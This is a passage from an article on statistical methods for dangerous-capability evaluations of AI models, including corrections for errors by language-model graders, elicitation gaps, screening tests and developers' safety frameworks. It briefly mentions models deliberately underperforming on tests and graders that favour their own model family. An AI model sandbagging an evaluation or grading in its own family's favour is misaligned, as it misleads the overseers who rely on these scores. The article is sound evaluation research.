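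Averaged over all 22 chemistry items, the students scored 71% and the chatbots 76%. A 10-point tolerance would treat these scores as agreeing. But on one item, about the conservation of matter, 98% of chatbot answers and 48% of student answers were correct. On another, which depended on a diagram, the chatbots scored 48% and the students 92%. If an evaluator follows the logic of partial invariance and compares the groups only on the 12 items that logistic regression didn't flag, the averages are 73% and 85%. The gap grows from 5 points to 12, which exceeds the tolerance.

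It isn't obvious which comparison is fairer. Interpreting diagrams is arguably part of chemistry, so an evaluator who drops those items measures a narrower ability. Zeinfeld and colleagues acknowledge that some of the DIF may come from tests that measure several skills at once.

Their Mantel-Haenszel analysis flagged all 20 items that logistic regression had flagged, but in the opposite direction, so by that analysis the diagram item favours the chatbots. Zeinfeld and colleagues consider the Mantel-Haenszel results noisy and prefer logistic regression. But noise is unlikely to reverse all 20 items, and a reversed sign in one of the analyses seems a more likely explanation.

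They also checked for false alarms by replacing the chatbots with random samples of people 50 times. Logistic regression should have flagged no items. It flagged none on the entrance exam but repeatedly flagged three chemistry items that barely correlated with the rest of the test. Evaluators could run the same check before trusting any DIF result.

### Separating the capability from the method

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) assumed that every test score depends on both the trait being measured and the method used to measure it. Researchers can't separate these two effects by measuring one trait with two methods, so Campbell and Fiske asked them to measure several traits with several methods and tabulate all the correlations.

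Suppose an evaluator tests 30 models on biology and hacking, using multiple-choice questions and open-ended tasks for each. The correlations between the invented scores are:

| | Biology, multiple choice | Hacking, multiple choice | Biology, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, multiple choice | 0.75 | | |
| Biology, open-ended | 0.55 | 0.40 | |
| Hacking, open-ended | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

Campbell and Fiske set four requirements:

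1. Two measures of the same capability should correlate clearly above zero. The values here are 0.55 for biology and 0.50 for hacking, so the tests pass.
2. Those correlations should be higher than the ones between tests that share neither capability nor method. These are 0.40 and 0.45, so the tests pass again.
3. They should also be higher than the correlations between different capabilities measured by the same method. These are 0.75 and 0.70, so the tests fail.
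4. The capabilities should relate to each other in the same pattern under every method, which an evaluator can check only with at least three capabilities.

The scores in this example depend more on the test's format than on its subject. An evaluator who looked only at the 0.55 might conclude that the two biology tests measured the same thing reasonably well.

Campbell and Fiske found the same failure in much of the psychological research they reviewed. In one study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy.

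AI benchmarks show a similar pattern. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 that gave usable rankings. They tested whether pairs of benchmarks correlated more strongly when they shared a concept, such as reasoning or refusal, or a score format. Both were associated with stronger correlations, but format had the larger coefficient (0.275 against 0.138). When they grouped formats only by whether a language model did the grading, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept coefficient disappeared.

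If two tests share an automated grader, their agreement is weak evidence that they measure the same capability. But the study doesn't isolate the grader's effect, because the benchmarks with different formats also contained different tasks. An evaluator could isolate that effect better by giving the same tasks in several formats.

Desai and colleagues also asked whether one underlying ability could predict models' answers on two benchmarks as well as two separate abilities could. They scored these predictions by AUC, the probability that a correct answer is ranked above an incorrect one. Using two abilities raised the AUC by 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks and by 0.011 for pairs that combined reasoning with knowledge, so there is little reason to treat reasoning and knowledge as different abilities on these benchmarks. The AUC rose by 0.062 for refusing harmful requests and refusing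 harmless ones, which suggests that those two abilities are distinct.

### Item difficulty for humans and machines

Item response theory replaces the straight line of the factor model with a curve, which suits answers that are either right or wrong:

*P*(correct) = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

*θ* is ability, and *b* is the item's difficulty, which works much like an intercept. The discrimination, *a*, corresponds to a loading, and *c* is the chance of guessing correctly. The Rasch model, the simplest version, sets *a* to 1 and *c* to 0. Under the Rasch model, an AI model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of answering an item of difficulty 0 correctly. If translating the item raises its difficulty to 1, the chance falls to 50%, even though the AI model hasn't changed.

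Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, measured such shifts. They gave 102 language models 250 mathematics problems from the benchmark MGSM in 11 languages. They also gave 103 models 400 questions from Global MMLU, a test of general knowledge, in seven languages. They compared item rankings across languages with Kendall's W, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated. On MGSM, W was 0.54 for difficulty but only 0.19 for discrimination. Comparing each language with English, they traced the instability to particular items that became harder or easier in translation, not to whole languages.

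Yet the ranking of the models was stable. When Dhar and colleagues used the Rasch model to select half of the MGSM items, the resulting ranking of held-out models correlated at 0.97 with the ranking from the full test. A developer who only wants to know which model is strongest could tolerate many items that aren't invariant. But a capability threshold is a fixed level, and a correct ranking doesn't show which models are above it.

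Humans and machines differ more than speakers of different languages do. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used 21 language models' answers to exam questions to estimate how difficult the questions were. The correlation between these estimates and difficulty for real students ranged from 0.13 on the US medical licensing exam to 0.39 on SAT mathematics. Of the third of medical questions that students found hardest, 70.4% were answered correctly by more than 90% of the models.

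A ceiling effect partly explains this weak correlation. About three-quarters of the medical questions were answered correctly by at least nine in ten models, so the questions varied little in how hard they were for models. The study is therefore stronger evidence that these exams can no longer place strong models on a human scale than that different questions are hard for models and students. Models also rarely failed questions that students found easy. Among the third of questions that students found easiest, at most 1.3% on any exam were ones that most models got wrong. This somewhat supports McCaslin and colleagues' inference from failure on an easy test, though the chemistry diagrams are a clear counterexample.

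Even ranking items correctly by difficulty isn't enough to set a threshold. In an example from *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026), difficulties estimated from language models' answers had a typical error of 1.90 on items whose difficulties ranged only from −2 to 2.

A similar problem can arise when people and language models grade the same answers. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of automated marking of short answers, found no reliable link between how much human graders agree with each other on an item and how closely language models match their grades. An evaluator who widens the tolerance on items where human graders disagree, as Omar and colleagues propose, may therefore be allowing for difficulties that the automated grader doesn't have.

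### Few models and leaked answers

Psychometric methods work best with hundreds of independent test-takers. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many derive from a few pre-trained ones. It is also unclear what population they represent. Zeinfeld and colleagues had 120 chatbot responses to each test, but these came from only six chatbots, and repeated runs of one chatbot are not independent test-takers.

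The number of models needed depends on the purpose. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies the small number of models relative to items as a challenge for reliable estimates. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026), however, reports stable difficulty estimates from 12 models of widely varying ability, with up to 32 runs per item. Repeated runs reduce the noise in each model's results, but they can't show whether the items will work the same way for a new model with different training.

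Some methods assume that they measure the same thing. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), the difficulty and discrimination of each item stay fixed while researchers estimate a model's ability. That is reasonable if models differ mainly in overall strength, but *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that models can also differ systematically in which items they do relatively well on. MMLU, for instance, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Improving a model's law score by 10 points raises its average across all these questions by 8.5 points, while the same improvement in chemistry raises it by 1.5.

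Leaked answers cause a more serious failure. Suppose a model can solve 40% of tasks it has never seen, but 20 of the 100 tasks in a test appeared with their solutions in its training data. If it passes all 20 and 40% of the rest, it scores 52% and crosses a threshold of 50%. An evaluator could detect the leak by comparing the model with older models that never saw the answers, because the 20 leaked tasks would show strong DIF. If all 100 tasks had leaked, every item would favour the model, so the advantage would look like ability in a DIF analysis, and the evaluator would need fresh tasks to discover the problem.

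A developer with one new model can't run a full test of invariance, but it can check whether disagreements cluster in one kind of task. In the original invented example, the automated grader alone passed 12 answers and the human graders alone passed three. Suppose 25 of the 100 tasks asked for a written laboratory plan, and ten of the 12 answers were plans while none of the three were. The automated score would then be 40 points too high on plans and about 1 point too low on everything else. On a test made up half of plans, the overall gap would be about 19 points instead of 9. With a 10-point tolerance, the grader would be accepted on the first test and rejected on the second, even though it graded each kind of task the same way on both.

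## Correcting for disagreement instead of tolerating it

A fixed cutoff, an equivalence margin and the Alternative Annotator Test all lead an evaluator to accept or reject a method. Some statisticians think no pass mark is needed. An evaluator who knows how often an automated grader makes each kind of mistake can estimate what the score would have been without them and report the uncertainty of that estimate. A poor grader is still usable, but its corrected scores have wider margins of error.

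Correction works only if the evaluator treats one method as correct. For grading, that is normally the human verdict. Elicitation has no such reference because nobody knows the most a model could do, so an evaluator can correct for gaps between graders but not for gaps between a lightweight test and a heavily elicited run.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a correction for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to language models that grade answers.

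The correction uses two properties of the grader. Sensitivity, another name for recall, is the share of right answers that it passes, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it fails. In the original invented example, with human verdicts taken as correct, sensitivity is 46/49, or 0.94, and specificity is 39/51, or 0.76. The grader passes most of the right answers and some of the wrong ones, so:

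observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This correction lowers the automated grader's score for the heavily elicited run from 58% to 49%. That adds no new information, because the human graders marked the same 100 answers and the correction reproduces their score. The correction is more useful for the lightweight run, which only the automated grader scored. It lowers that run's score from 44% to about 29%.

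Subtracting the 9-point bias would have given 35%. The Rogan-Gladen figure is lower because the bias depends on how often the model is right. The more wrong answers a model gives, the more chances the grader has to pass one by mistake. This grader overstates true scores below about 79% and understates those above it. The correction also widens the gap between the two runs from 14 points to 20.

The corrected score is less precise. With 100 tasks, the lightweight run's 44% has a standard error of about 5 points. The correction divides this by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.70, so the error grows to 7 points. Even that figure assumes that the evaluator knows sensitivity and specificity exactly, although they come from only 49 right answers and 51 wrong ones. Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty. If *p* is the observed rate, θ the corrected rate, *q₁* the sensitivity and *q₀*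 the specificity, the variance is:

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)²*q₀*(1 − *q₀*)/*m₀* + θ²*q₁*(1 − *q₁*)/*m₁*] / (*q₀* + *q₁* − 1)²

Here *n* is the number of machine-graded answers, and *m₀* and *m₁* are the numbers of wrong and right answers in the human-graded sample. The standard error rises to 9.4 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 11% to 47%. The whole interval is below the 50% threshold, so the developer could still conclude that the model fell short in that run.

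The denominator before squaring, Youden's *J*, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. When *J* is small, the correction can produce impossible scores. On the hard tasks described earlier, where passes were rare, sensitivity is 2/5 and specificity is 83/95, so *J* is only 0.27. If the grader passed 10% of answers in another run on those tasks, the corrected score would be about −10%.

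This happens with real data too. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one catalog's specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of its four corrected rates fell below zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automated grader flagged no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. The corrected rate was zero or less because there was no signal to rescale.

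### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a large machine-graded sample with a small human-graded one. The evaluator subtracts the machine grader's average error on the small sample from its score on the large one. This does not require estimating the grader's sensitivity or specificity.

Suppose the developer has the model attempt another 1,000 tasks of the same kind with heavy elicitation, and the automated grader passes 56% of the answers. The grader's pass rate was 9 points too high on the 100 human-graded answers, so subtracting 9 points gives an estimated pass rate of 47%.

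A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human score and adjusts it by a fraction, λ, of the difference between the two automated scores:

estimate = human score on small sample + λ × (automated score on large sample − automated score on small sample)

The evaluator chooses λ to minimise the variance of the estimate, so λ is near zero when the grader is poor. Here λ is about 0.66, and the estimate is 49% + 0.66 × (56% − 58%), or about 48%.

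| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Automated score, uncorrected | 56% | 1.6 points |
| 100 human verdicts alone | 49% | 5.0 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 46% | 5.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 47% | 4.1 points |
| PPI++ | 48% | 3.7 points |

The uncorrected score has the smallest standard error, but that error leaves out the bias. Rogan-Gladen does slightly worse here than ignoring the automated grader. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan-Gladen in large samples unless the grader is perfect. They also show that no standard method beats a well-tuned PPI++ for pass/fail verdicts.

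Lee and colleagues worked out when Rogan-Gladen is worth using. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% before the correction can beat using the same human effort to grade the test directly, even with unlimited machine-graded answers. They tested seven language-model graders on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and none was good enough. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

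PPI++ saves more human work, but even with unlimited machine grading it still needs a fraction 1 − φ² of the original number of human verdicts, where φ is the correlation between the two graders' verdicts. The invented grader's φ is 0.71, so the developer would still need about half as many. According to *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026), earlier work showed that corrections can at best halve the number of human verdicts needed when the grader is only as accurate as the model under test. This will often be true for evaluators of the strongest models, who have no stronger model to use as a grader.

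### Results on real verdicts

Chen and colleagues tested the corrections on human votes from Chatbot Arena, using three pairs of models with 414 to 494 votes each and GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as graders. They gave the methods a random 10% of the votes and treated the rest as unknown. Over 1,000 random splits, the uncorrected 90% intervals in some cases never contained the true win rate, while the PPI++ intervals contained it about as often as they should.

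PPI++ intervals averaged 27 to 30 percentage points wide, compared with 35 to 44 for the original prediction-powered method and 76 to 96 for Rogan-Gladen. But the 40 to 50 human votes in each sample would have given an interval of roughly 25 points on their own, by the standard formula. These graders were weak, with *J* between 0.14 and 0.46, and seem to have added little or no precision.

Correction is easier with a better grader. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a language model judged whether pairs of reviewers made the same criticism of a scientific paper, with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. The Rogan-Gladen correction hardly changed rates near 20% and did not alter the study's main conclusions. But the same error rates would reduce a raw rate of 5% to about 2%, because more than half of the apparent matches would be mistakes. An evaluator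 looking for rare successes at a dangerous task therefore needs a very accurate estimate of specificity.

### Skewed Score: modelling graders and models together

Both corrections produce one adjusted score, but they don't show why the graders differ. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, estimate the effects of the grader and of the tested model together, using a Bayesian generalised linear model. For marks from 1 to 10, the simplest version with two models is:

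φ = β₀ + β₁*G* + β₂*M*

In this formula, *G* is +1 for the automated grader and −1 for the human, and *M* is +1 for model A and −1 for model B. Here φ is a position on a hidden quality scale, not a correlation. Cutpoints *c_j* divide the scale into the ten marks, so that logit *P*(mark ≤ *j*) = *c_j* − φ. The graders differ by 2β₁ and the models by 2β₂, and the Bayesian method gives a range of plausible values for each difference.

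Evaluators can add a coefficient for each combination of grader and model to check whether a grader favours models from its own family, and one for each combination of grader and question to find the questions on which graders disagree. With several graders, they can use the framework to estimate how strict each one is and to compare humans with automated graders as groups. They can also estimate how much each grader rewards longer answers, and whether any grader prefers A to B and B to C, but C to A.

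All the paper's examples use simulated data about a fictional researcher, so they show what the framework can detect, not how real graders behave. In these examples, the automated grader was stricter than the researcher, and model A did better than model B with either grader. Two automated graders seemed to favour models from their own families, although the uncertainty intervals overlapped.

Dubois and colleagues found a Krippendorff's alpha below zero, which would normally be a reason to reject the grader. Alpha rose substantially when they removed each grader's average strictness from the predicted marks. The disagreement had come mostly from consistent differences in the graders' standards, which an evaluator can correct, rather than from random marking.

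The length term needs more care. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that correcting for length on SummEval lowered recovery of the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43, because people also gave longer summaries higher scores. *Skewed Score* models a separate length effect for each grader, so an evaluator can compare the automated grader's length preference with the human's and correct only the difference.

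### RAND's comparison of grading methods

An evaluator can also reduce the errors before correcting them. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of instructing a language model to grade open-ended work:

- **Single rubric:** one prompt contains the whole marking scheme.
- **Metaprompting:** a language model first rewrites the marking scheme in more detail.
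- **List of items:** the grader checks each required element separately.
- **Criteria decomposition:** a language model splits the scheme into weighted criteria and subcriteria.
- **DSPy:** software adjusts the prompt to reduce errors on synthetic examples.

They tested these methods with five language models on four benchmarks that experts had graded. PERSUADE contains school essays, HarmBench contains responses to harmful requests, and BioTAQ contains answers to specialist biology questions. In TwistDNA, AI agents try to order DNA through a supplier's software. The table gives GPT-4.1's average distance from the expert score, as a percentage of the marking scale.

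| Method | PERSUADE | HarmBench | BioTAQ | TwistDNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 13.4 | 9.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| Metaprompting | 13.1 | 43.6 | 12.9 | 13.3 |
| List of items | not tested | not tested | 14.4 | 8.6 |
| Criteria decomposition | 13.6 | 23.5 | not tested | not tested |
| DSPy | 20.2 | 46.9 | 12.2 | 18.8 |

The single rubric was the best or nearly the best method on every benchmark. Dev and colleagues suggest that DSPy did badly because it fitted the synthetic examples too closely. There were exceptions with other models, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose error on BioTAQ fell from 26.3% to 15.5% when items were checked separately.

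On the essays, GPT-4.1 with a single rubric was also closer to the experts than three non-experts were. On BioTAQ, its advantage was not statistically significant after Dev and colleagues adjusted for differences between individual graders. It cost about 1,500 times less than the non-experts on both benchmarks.

Average distance combines bias and scatter, so we can't tell from a 12% error how much of it a correction could remove. Still, a more accurate grader has a higher *J* and loses less precision when corrected. Trying a plain prompt first takes little effort.

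### Carrying errors over to a new model

It is most convenient to measure the grader's errors once and apply the correction to every later model. Rogan-Gladen then assumes that the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, while prediction-powered inference assumes that its average error does. Lee and colleagues show that only Rogan-Gladen remains unbiased when the new model differs only in how many answers it gets right. This explains why the two estimates for the lightweight run differ (29% and 35%).

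Neither method is safe if the new model gives a different kind of answer. For example, a stronger model might truly succeed on 60% of tasks, but often with solutions that the invented grader marks wrong, so that sensitivity falls from 0.94 to 0.70. The measured success rate would be 51%, which is too low but still above the 50% threshold. Rogan-Gladen with the old error rates would then lower it to 40%, and the developer would miss that the model had crossed the threshold.

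Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found an error of this kind in real data. The language models Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, and Mistral Large graded their answers. On biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but Mistral was much worse at judging Gemma's answers (*J* = 0.09) than Qwen's (*J* = 0.38).

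| Method | Gemma minus Qwen, biology | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | |
| Uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate human labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting with shared error rates gave a worse estimate than no correction and still put the wrong model ahead. PPI++ put the right model ahead but overestimated the difference. On mathematics, where the models were almost equal, the difference in *J* was small enough to be due to chance, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

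Gemma and Qwen are both small models, so this is evidence that a grader's errors can differ between models, but it doesn't show how those errors change as models get stronger. RAND's figures have a similar limitation because the BioTAQ answers all came from Mistral-7B, a small model far behind the current frontier.

Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model and the difference between the two, with confidence intervals, but treats these as warning signs, not as proof that sharing error rates is safe. Checking these values requires human verdicts on the new model's answers. A developer with those verdicts can use them directly in PPI++, so it has much less reason to reuse old error rates.

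Error rates can also vary within one test, as they did for the laboratory plans in the previous section, so a correction based on one mixture of tasks would fail on another. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a version of its method that lets error rates differ between groups of answers, but each group then needs enough human verdicts of its own.

### Graders that favour their own family

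Developers often have a practical reason to grade a model with another of their models, particularly when the answers are sensitive. If the grader is biased towards models in its own family, error rates measured on other companies' models will not reflect that bias.

*Play Favorites* (2025) found that Claude and GPT graders gave higher scores to other models in their own families after controlling for quality, while Llama and Mistral graders did not. Controlling for quality is essential because a strong model's high scores for its own answers may be deserved. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore measures self-preference as the difference between a model's score for its own answer and an independent "gold" judgment.

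Other results suggest that the effect is not universal. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten language models judged selections of story constraints, which carry no trace of writing style. Self-preference disappeared when the models didn't know who had made a selection. When a selection was labelled as their own, they raised its score whether or not the label was true, and they lowered the scores of selections labelled as someone else's.

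Hiding authorship is therefore an easy precaution, but it may not be enough for ordinary text, where a grader might respond to a familiar style. Comparing the grader's verdicts on the model under test with human verdicts would reveal any remaining favouritism. Favouritism raises the model's score, so for a dangerous capability it would usually cause a false alarm.

### Errors in the human verdicts

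All of these corrections move the automated score towards the human one, so they also reproduce human mistakes. Suppose the human graders in the original example wrongly failed six of the 12 answers that only the automated grader passed. The true score would then be 55%, which is above the threshold and closer to the automated grader's 58% than to the human graders' 49%. The correction would still return 49%, and adding more human verdicts with the same fault would only narrow the interval around that wrong score.

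Lee and colleagues assume that human graders agree or have a set procedure for resolving disagreements, but Dev and colleagues caution that wrong expert labels may prevent their benchmarks from showing further improvements in grading. Human verdicts also need to be independent of the automated grader. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the human labelling form displayed the automated verdict, which may have swayed people towards it and made the grader look more accurate than it was.

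### A tolerance for uncertainty

Correction removes the need to decide how far apart two graders may be, but the evaluator still has to decide how much uncertainty is acceptable. In the case with 1,000 extra tasks, the PPI++ interval runs from about 40% to 55%, which includes the 50% threshold. If the true score were 49%, the evaluator would need about 3,300 human verdicts to show with 95% confidence that it was below 50%, even with unlimited automated grading. Without automated grading, that number rises to about 6,800.

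In *Skewed Score*, Dubois and colleagues reintroduce a tolerance by suggesting that an evaluator who finds a small difference between graders can define a "region of practical equivalence", a range of differences too small to matter. A common choice is 0.18 either way on the log-odds scale, or about 4.5 percentage points for a model scoring near 50%. The invented grader's 9-point bias is about twice that. The 0.18 figure is a convention, like the cutoffs for kappa.

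A limit on uncertainty is easier to defend than a tolerance for bias. A developer can meet the limit by collecting more human verdicts, and can estimate before testing how many it will need. But if a model is close to the threshold, the developer may run out of time or experts while the interval still includes 50%, and the correction doesn't determine what the developer should do then.

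## Acting on the highest credible result

A developer that can't tell which side of the threshold a model is on still has to decide whether to add safeguards. On the precautionary view, it should act on the highest credible result, even if all the other results are lower.

The argument rests on a difference between success and failure. If a model breaks into a well-defended test network, it has the ability to do so. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the evaluators may have given it poor tools, too little time or an unhelpful prompt. Suppose *C* is the highest score a model could reach on a set of tasks, and *gⱼ* is how far the elicitation in run *j* falls short of drawing that out. Random error aside, the score in run *j* is:

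*sⱼ* = *C* − *gⱼ*, where *gⱼ* ≥ 0

Every score is then a lower bound on *C*, and the highest score is the bound closest to *C*. Averaging it with weaker runs would move the estimate further from *C*. In the invented example, the lightweight run's 44% is no reason to doubt the heavily elicited run, because less elicitation should produce a lower score.

A result is credible if the grading is sound, the model solved the tasks without seeing the answers, and a plausible misuser could give the model similar help.

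### The elicitation gap

Researchers call the shortfall *gⱼ* the elicitation gap. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, credits Apollo Research, METR and the UK AI Security Institute with diagnosing the problem. It cites METR's 2024 finding that, on certain agentic tasks, changing the elicitation made much more difference than changing the model version.

Researchers at the UK institute have since measured part of the gap. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks. They raised the token budget, which limits how much text a model can read and write in one attempt. The budget rose from a typical 64,000 tokens to 5 million on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and from 1 million to 10 million on the mathematics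 benchmark FrontierMath. Models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and in half the attempts they learned whether each answer was right.

| Benchmark | Gain from a larger token budget | Gain from repeated submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.9 points | 17.3 points |
| FrontierMath | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.3 | 14.4 |
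| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The gains in the two columns can't be added together because they overlap: extra submissions also use tokens. The FrontierMath figures also come from only 12 problems. Still, the gap clearly varies too much between benchmarks for an evaluator to correct for it by adding a fixed number of points to every score.

The gap also seems to be growing. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving at fairly small budgets, while later models generally kept improving. A test that uses the same budget every year may therefore underestimate each new generation of models by more than the last.

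McFadyen and colleagues also analysed earlier results from ten models on 71 hacking puzzles, with budgets of up to 50 million tokens. They measured how fast scores rose over the last doubling of the budget. For example, a model that went from 60% at 25 million tokens to 62% at 50 million would be gaining about 6.6 points per tenfold increase in budget. All ten were still gaining at least 1 point per tenfold increase at the limit, so even their highest scores probably understate what they could do.

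A flat curve wouldn't prove that a model had reached its ceiling either, since timeouts and step limits can also flatten it. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used the same basic setup for every model and didn't test specialised tools or fine-tuning, which could widen the gap further. A model may also underperform deliberately. In that case, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* suggests that either evaluators find elicitation that overcomes this or OpenAI uses a conservative upper bound on how the model would score if it weren't holding back.

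Whether a gain is relevant to misuse depends on the feedback that someone misusing the model would get. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when models learned whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 when they didn't. Someone breaking into a computer network usually finds out quickly whether an attempt worked, but a novice following a model's laboratory instructions may not find out for weeks. A score that depends on instant feedback is therefore less credible as a measure of biological risk.

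The scoring was generous too. An attempt counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct, even if the model later replaced the right answer with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission in the attempts without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench. But they left out the multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam, which a model with feedback and enough attempts could answer by elimination.

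### Lightweight tests as screening tests

A lightweight test, like a medical screening test, identifies which models need closer examination. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are not yet at the frontier, starts with low-cost evaluations for this reason. The most important measure of such a test is its miss rate, the share of dangerous models it lets through.

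Suppose a developer has 100 model versions, ten of which would score above the capability threshold in a full evaluation. It could use either of two lightweight tests to decide which versions need full evaluation.

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous versions flagged | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Other versions flagged | 30 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| Agreement with full evaluations | 70% | 96% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.73 |

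Test A is the better screening test despite its low kappa, because it misses no dangerous versions and still saves the developer 60 full evaluations. Test B agrees with the full evaluations much more often, and its kappa is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale, but it misses four dangerous versions.

The agreement tolerance for a screening test is therefore one-sided. Suppose lightweight scores for past models averaged 14 points below the full scores, and the differences had a standard deviation of 5 points. Models that would score exactly 50% in a full evaluation would average 36% on the lightweight test. To catch 95% of such models, the developer should order a full evaluation whenever the lightweight score is at least 36 − 1.645 × 5, or about 28%.

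The invented model's 44% is far above this alert score, so the developer would run a full evaluation even though 44% is below the capability threshold. A lightweight score can be up to 22 points lower than the full score and still trigger a full evaluation for a model at the threshold. If the lightweight score is too high, the only harm is an unnecessary full evaluation. A model that would score 45% on the full evaluation would trigger one about three-quarters of the time, compared with only about 1% of the time for a model that would score 30%.

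Few models have crossed any given threshold, which makes the miss rate hard to estimate. If a lightweight test has flagged all ten dangerous models it has been tried on, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, because a test with that miss rate would flag ten in a row about 5% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5% would require testing 59 dangerous models without a miss.

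The alert score can also become outdated. Suppose the next generation of models gains more from heavy elicitation, and the average difference grows from 14 points to 24. A model at the threshold would then average 26% on the lightweight test, and a developer that kept the alert score at 28% would miss about 64% of such models. The developer should therefore run full evaluations on some of the models that the lightweight test has cleared, and lower the alert score if the difference has grown.

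### What developers' frameworks require

The frameworks in force in late 2026 contain much of this reasoning but few numbers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) aims to measure "the full extent of model capabilities" before deployment and during development. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) calls for tools and computing power that match the systems people are likely to build with the model. It also calls for conservative evaluations, because others may put much more effort into elicitation than Google did.

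Google makes an exception for AI research, since it doesn't expect anyone else to try significantly harder at this than Google does. It may therefore also judge this capability by how much its own research has sped up. This is reasonable while Google uses its models for research as intensively as anyone, but would be risky if another group found a better way to use them.

In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force since July 2026, Anthropic promises "significant effort" to investigate the case that a model is risky, but its rules for risk reports don't set a level of elicitation or a numerical margin. A promise this general leaves room for lapses. Anthropic (2026) records in the policy's change history that some of its 2024 evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or prompting the model to reason step by step. The company thought the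 risk of substantial under-elicitation was low, but began tracking such gaps. It also extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed elicitation.

Developers also use early-warning tests. Google sets "alert thresholds" to warn it when a model may reach a critical capability level before the next full assessment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats some tests much like screening tests, which can help rule out that a model has crossed a threshold but can't establish that it has. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy had a preliminary assessment before a comprehensive one.

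When a model reaches one of Google's alert thresholds, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level and plans a response. If the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant, the response may include changing the alert threshold. That could correct a threshold that was too sensitive, but it also lets the company change the threshold after seeing the result. Outsiders could judge such a change more easily if Google published the old and new thresholds and its reasons for the change.

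The frameworks are vaguest about safety margins. Google refers to a "safety buffer" and says it may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if rapid progress makes the buffer inadequate. OpenAI applies "appropriate safety margins" and has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. Neither company says how large its margin is. Anthropic once had a numerical margin, a "6x scaling buffer", but reported in 2024 that its techniques couldn't predict such a buffer with confidence. A published number would be easier to check, but only if the developer could measure whether it had kept to it.

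### Lucky results

The highest of several noisy results is likely to be one that luck has pushed up. If *n* independent measurements have the same true score μ and the same standard deviation σ, the expected highest result is:

μ + *c_n*σ
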